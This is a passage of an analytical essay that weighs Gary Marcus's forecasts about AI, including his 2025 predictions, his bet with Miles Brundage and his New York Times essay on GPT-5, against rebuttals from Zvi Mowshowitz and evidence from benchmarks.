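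Mowshowitz considered two of the nine predictions clear enough to score. Marcus predicted that driverless taxis would be common by 2029 but available in fewer than half of the world's cities of over 100,000 people. Mowshowitz called this well defined and reasonable. Marcus also predicted that humanoid home robots over five feet tall would still be demonstrations, not in widespread release. Mowshowitz wanted a number for "widespread" but thought the prediction mostly clear. It was the one he offered to bet against, provided that "widespread" meant that people who wanted a robot and had the money could get one.

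That bet would have been a good one to make, because the two men disagree about the answer and a shopper could check it. The early evidence favours Marcus. In September 2026, he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, as saying that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a human (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). But Mowshowitz's condition is about whether people can buy one, so a fairly useless robot could satisfy it.

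Mowshowitz wrote that the nine predictions together describe a consistent world in which the intelligence of LLMs levels off and they never become much more useful than they were in 2025. He didn't expect this, but called it possible.

### The 25 predictions for 2025

Marcus had published a longer list at the turn of 2025, and the deadline for those predictions has already passed. He made 25 predictions, 17 with high confidence, six with medium confidence and two with low confidence. The labels improved on the tweet because they let readers check whether he was right more often when he was more confident.

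At the end of the year, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, without identifying the exception. That is 94%, about what "high confidence" should mean. But many of the 17 were predictions that something would stay the same. Hallucinations, "reasoning flubs" and a lack of reliability would "continue to haunt" generative AI, and copyright lawsuits would continue. Marcus also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. One of his readers said that even 5% to 10% in a single year would be massive.

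Prominent people disagreed with some of the predictions. Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, while the first prediction on Marcus's list was that there would be no AGI. Taylor marked Musk's forecast mostly false. She found that most of the forecasts she checked about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

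The forecast about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, is more debatable. Marcus wrote that they would be "endlessly hyped" and far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, agreed that agents had fallen short. He described ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport had interviewed Marcus, so his conclusion isn't fully independent, but the drop-down example doesn't depend on Marcus's theory. Newport's complaint was that other kinds of work had no equivalent to the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. Marcus's forecast looks much better if programming counts as a very narrow use case, but programming is a large profession.

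Marcus did less well with a medium-confidence prediction that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. By December he was calling 2025 the year of the peak bubble and saying valuations might rise before they fell.

He also returned to GPT-5, this time with low confidence and better wording. He wrote that there could still be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, meaning a huge leap across the board "as judged by community consensus". Grading the prediction now depended on how people received OpenAI's products rather than on what OpenAI called them.

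### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

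They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film and explain its characters and plot twists
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two more, writing legal briefs without made-up cases and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require expert ability. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI manages the first six, Brundage still needs two of the hardest four.

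Brundage risks $20,000 to gain $2,000, which would normally make sense only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. But both men promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. They also warned readers not to infer from the odds that Marcus lacked confidence. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

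The terms are much more careful than those of the March tweet. A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide the outcome, and can take months to do so. Success must be possible with modest resources, and the two sides suggest a limit of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Ten completely separate systems, one for each task, don't count. After a mathematician raised concerns about the proof task, the two sides narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, all of which the AI has to translate correctly. "Pulitzer-calibre" will always be a matter of taste, but both sides have agreed to let the panel judge it. Mowshowitz did not mention the bet when he complained about Marcus's vague wording in *AI #123*, although it has the sort of threshold he was asking for.

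In his list for 2025, Marcus had made a related forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year. Taylor marked it correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The bet has about a year left to run. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

This is probably too low. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz covered the results in a post, which the podcast of his blog carries in audio as *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Translating known proofs is a different skill, but it would be surprising if it remained far out of reach. The judges may also have to decide whether a great mathematical result counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and how much human help to allow.

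Creative writing looks further off. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster asked whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as the admired *Counterfeit Monkey*, or into an excellent visual novel. According to both AI models the forecaster consulted, it clearly couldn't yet.

Brundage could still win if AI failed both the Pulitzer and the Oscar tasks, but it would then have to complete all of the other eight. Three of those explicitly forbid the AI to make things up, so his chances depend heavily on whether AI keeps hallucinating, as Marcus has consistently predicted.

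## GPT-5 and the New York Times essay, August 2025 onward

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many people expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Marcus had used GPT-5's absence as a benchmark in his predictions for 2024. The release prompted him to write an essay for The New York Times. Mowshowitz, who usually gives Marcus a few paragraphs, answered with a full-length rebuttal.

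### Seven reused predictions

In late July, Marcus guaranteed in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5* that the new model would blow minds and "totally eclipse GPT-4". He also made seven pessimistic predictions. GPT-5 would still make stupid errors that nobody could foresee, reason unreliably and hallucinate fluently. Developers would be unable to reliably connect its output to other programs. It would not be AGI, and nobody would have worked out how to keep it aligned with human values. Finally, LLMs would turn out to be only part of the solution, and historians writing in 2043 would say the field had overemphasised them.

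At the end, Marcus disclosed that he had copied virtually every word from *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, posted on Christmas Day 2022, and replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5". He thought the original had been "right on the money". In January 2025, he had written in *Review of past predictions* that the seven predictions largely held for every model released in 2024, though the seventh was still pending.

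The joke has a serious point, since complaints that need no revision after two and a half years are probably about persistent problems. But the same sentences fit two very different models partly because they contain no error rates, so they don't show how much the errors have declined. The original argument also relied on rumours that GPT-4 had essentially the same design as GPT-3, whereas GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The prediction about connecting to other programs has held up worst, because programming agents work by passing commands to other software, though Marcus can partly defend it by pointing to the word "reliably".

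### The verdict after two days

Two days after the launch, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5* that the model was overhyped and underwhelming. About 3,000 people had successfully petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August had dropped from 75% to 14% in an hour. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and confused the parts of objects in pictures.

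After about an hour with GPT-5, Marcus called it "not a terrible model" and reported that it had answered several of his first questions correctly and failed badly only on images. He said his worst mistake had been assuming OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable. He didn't mention his guarantee that minds would be blown, which by his own account had also failed.

Marcus mainly argued, as he had about GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, that the big leaps had stopped. He wrote that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But he was comparing GPT-4 with its predecessor from almost three years before and GPT-5 with a rival's newest model, and a new model will rarely look like a leap over the best one from a month earlier.

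Marcus also explained what he meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That definition would fit cars, which have become much faster and safer since the 1920s but still get stuck in traffic.

Marcus thought a new study from Arizona State University was even worse news for the industry. The researchers had found that step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in the training data, which he had been arguing since 1998. They had trained models from scratch in a controlled setting, though Marcus said they had shown the problem in the latest models. Applying the result to GPT-5 therefore requires further argument.

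### The essay in the Times

On 3 September, Marcus (2025) made his case to a much larger audience in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*. He called GPT-5 a step forward that fell short of what Altman had led people to expect. He wrote that it failed some simple maths questions, "couldn't count reliably" and sometimes gave absurd answers to old riddles, but acknowledged that it hallucinated less than its predecessors.

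Marcus then argued that scaling had worked for a while but had started to falter over the past year. He said Grok 4 was only moderately better than Grok 2 despite receiving 100 times as much training, and that Meta's very large Llama 4 had mostly disappointed people. He wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote.

He also wanted governments to hold AI companies accountable for harms such as deepfakes, cybercrime and copyright infringement, and to fund research other than scaling. He suggested three directions from cognitive science: building systems that maintain an explicit model of the world, giving them basic concepts such as time and causality from the start, and combining several mechanisms instead of relying on the LLM for everything, as companies now do. He thought the third, the neurosymbolic approach, might well eclipse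 pure scaling by the end of the decade.

### Was GPT-5 on trend?

Mowshowitz replied that AI was still progressing rapidly, including towards AGI. He was arguing against the White House as much as against Marcus. White House official Sriram Krishnan had tweeted that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong", and many people in government read the Times.

He conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on o3, released that April. But it was a very large improvement on the original GPT-4. He thought the jump felt small because users had already experienced most of it. OpenAI had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and had little competition. It released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at various points Anthropic or Google arguably had the best model.

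The measurements mostly support him. Epoch AI compared the models by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is about 5.2 doublings, then 4.6 over a slightly shorter period, so the time horizon doubled every six to six and a half months in both cases. Epoch's other comparisons are less informative, because it deliberately chose tests on which the earlier model had struggled, which left plenty of room for improvement.

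Epoch AI also keeps an index that combines many benchmarks. After the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Mowshowitz can cite the 14-point rate as evidence that AI was not slowing down, but the 6-point rate supports Marcus's case because it suggests that progress would have been much slower without a new technique.

Neither figure measures how useful people found the models. Marcus had told The New Yorker that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025 models were a lot more useful than 2024 models. Newport repeated the remark on his own site in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Mowshowitz wrote that most of the questions he now asked GPT-5 wouldn't have been worth putting to the original GPT-4. He thought people who asked easy questions would barely notice a smarter model, which would explain both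 impressions. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford wrote that the early consensus among testers with good track records was "meh". One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work.

Marcus was right that the GPT-5 launch felt disappointing, but one month is weak evidence about a trend that both sides measure in years.

Marcus also called GPT-5 bad news for investors, but Mowshowitz asked whether anyone had noticed AI stocks move. Share prices only reflect what investors believe, though, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Fortune (2025) counted the disappointment with GPT-5 among several warning signs of a bubble. Marcus has since relied more on the financial argument. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he wrote that even if the technology is improving, it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. That could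 be true regardless of how well GPT-5 fitted the trend.

### The argument about size

The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected on Twitter that Marcus had used GPT-5 as evidence that scaling had failed without mentioning that it was not a scaled-up model. Marcus called the objection intellectually dishonest. He said that he had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, that GPT-5 was surely bigger, and that OpenAI had repeatedly implied as much. Hashim answered that GPT-5 was "categorically" not ten times the scale of GPT-4, and that plenty of evidence suggested it was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February.

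Marcus replied that if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-5, this was even more reason to think the company knew scaling had reached diminishing returns. Mowshowitz sided with Hashim, calling his statement "flat out true". He thought OpenAI had found it more economical to use its computing power to serve users and let the model reason for longer.

OpenAI had not disclosed the size of either model, so all three men were more certain than the public facts allowed. As Lockwood noted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's public prices for developers were 10 to 15 times as high for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which probably reflects its size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more computing power in training than GPT-5. Epoch also noted that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times as much as GPT-4 did. Measured by training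 compute, GPT-5 may therefore have been somewhat bigger than GPT-4, as Marcus said, without coming near the hundredfold increase that was normal between GPT generations.

Epoch's explanation for the choice weakens Marcus's fallback argument. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including the rewards for correct answers that produce reasoning models. Epoch suggested, as a rough illustration, that GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, tripling post-training for an extra $4 million was at least as useful as tripling pre-training for an extra $400 million. A company facing those prices would choose post-training even if pre-training still worked as well as it always had.

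OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a model continuing the old trend would have used about half of the company's chips for three months. Hashim edits Transformer, and the article relied heavily on Epoch, so the article is not independent support for his side.

A model that OpenAI didn't scale up cannot show "decisively" what scaling would have done. GPT-4.5 was better evidence for Marcus, because it was a real attempt at a bigger model and many people found it disappointing, but he left it out of the essay. His Grok 4 example was reasonable. Transformer agreed that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, though some people blamed xAI's training methods.

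Mowshowitz conceded part of the underlying claim. He wrote that simply making models larger had "lost steam" in relative terms because of the cost. But he didn't consider this news, since o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 had already shown it.

### What Altman promised and when AGI might come

Mowshowitz also objected to the opening of the Times essay, where Marcus wrote that Altman had "implied" GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. Mowshowitz replied that Altman had never claimed GPT-5 would be AGI, or that AGI would arrive in 2025. This is correct, but Marcus had made a weaker claim. At the launch, Altman had compared using GPT-5 to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". That comparison comes fairly close to Marcus's definition of AGI in the essay, which was AI as smart and flexible as any human expert.

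Marcus and Mowshowitz were closer on dates than the tone of their exchange suggests. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Marcus on Twitter about AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus answered that they might agree on 8 to 15 and that four still seemed "awfully unlikely". Counting from 2025, that range is 2033 to 2040. Mowshowitz took it to imply a median of about 2036, five years later than his own loosely held 2031. He also said he could see defending a median of 2040 or later for someone who doubted that anything like current methods would lead to AGI, as Marcus does.

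Marcus and Mowshowitz barely disagreed about 2027. Mowshowitz took "by 2027" to mean before the year began, and he considered AGI in 2026 effectively impossible. He would also lay large odds against AGI in 2027. He also wasn't defending the industry's forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz called that definitively false and marked himself down for having doubted it too politely. Marcus has since extended his forecast by a year. In December 2026 he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a report from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

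Marcus expected AI to match human experts in 8 to 15 years, and it bothered Mowshowitz that Marcus left this forecast out of his New York Times essay. Few readers would have guessed it from the headline and text. Mowshowitz thought such a forecast called for urgent preparation, and he saw officials using GPT-5 as a reason not to prepare.

Mowshowitz calls passages in the essay misleading much more often than he calls them false. Marcus's individual sentences hold up reasonably well, apart from the word "decisively". The reply is therefore more useful for judging what the essay would lead a reader to believe than for grading Marcus's forecasts.

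### Failing once and failing often

The clearest case is the line about counting, which Mowshowitz said rested on a single adversarial example, a question built or selected to make a model fail. He said the same of the riddles. GPT-5 would solve a real old riddle, but people had found altered versions that looked like famous ones and had different answers. For instance, if a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all of them, a model that has seen the original puzzle many times may still send the farmer back and forth.

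Such a failure proves that someone can make the model fail. A critic would need a sample of ordinary questions to show that the model fails often, and repeated failures under favourable conditions to suggest that it cannot do the task at all. If a model gets 1% of counting questions wrong, a critic who tries a hundred has a 63% chance of finding at least one error to post.

"Couldn't count reliably" is literally true of such a model if "reliably" means every time, but most newspaper readers would probably think it meant the model was bad at counting. Marcus had reason to know better, because his August post mentioned that OpenAI had already fixed some early problems with counting the letters in "blueberries". Litt, who had been unimpressed by GPT-5's mathematics, also thought the Times passage would mislead people about what such models could do.

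Adversarial examples still matter to Marcus's theory. If a model solves a famous riddle but fails when one detail changes, it may have been matching a pattern without following the logic. Such failures are good evidence about how the model works, but much weaker evidence about how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had made a related complaint in February 2025. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for tables of facts about American states and Canadian provinces, found mistakes, and described AGI as an example of "the madness of crowds". But he had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o from the previous May. Todd put the questions to o1, which cost $20 a month, and saw none of the errors Marcus had listed. He acknowledged that the tables probably still contained some mistakes. He skipped the question about vowels in the names of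 Canadian provinces and asked about American states because he was running out of patience.

Todd's test is decent evidence that Marcus had described an outdated product, but neither man measured an error rate. They discussed it on Twitter and, by Todd's account, smoothed things over a bit. Todd said he had felt unsure about the post after publishing it. One reader commented that Marcus was willing to admit mistakes when people pointed them out without attacking him. Another had tried this three or four times and found Marcus's responses frustrating.

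*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 86%. Small error rates compound here as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get ten answers in a row right only about 74% of the time.

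These questions are harder for models than ordinary ones. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a human. The scores therefore don't measure how often a typical user will see an error. They do show that the best models can nearly always answer easy questions but can't be trusted to do so every time, which supports Marcus on reliability and Mowshowitz on ability.

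Trick questions have also become a weaker test. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions that includes many of them, used to report that ordinary people outscored every model. That claim has since been crossed out, though the human score of 83.7% came from only nine people.

In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. Marcus had also found problems with images in August 2025, when GPT-5 handled several of his first questions but did badly when he asked it to draw pictures. Kelly's team only asked models to read images.
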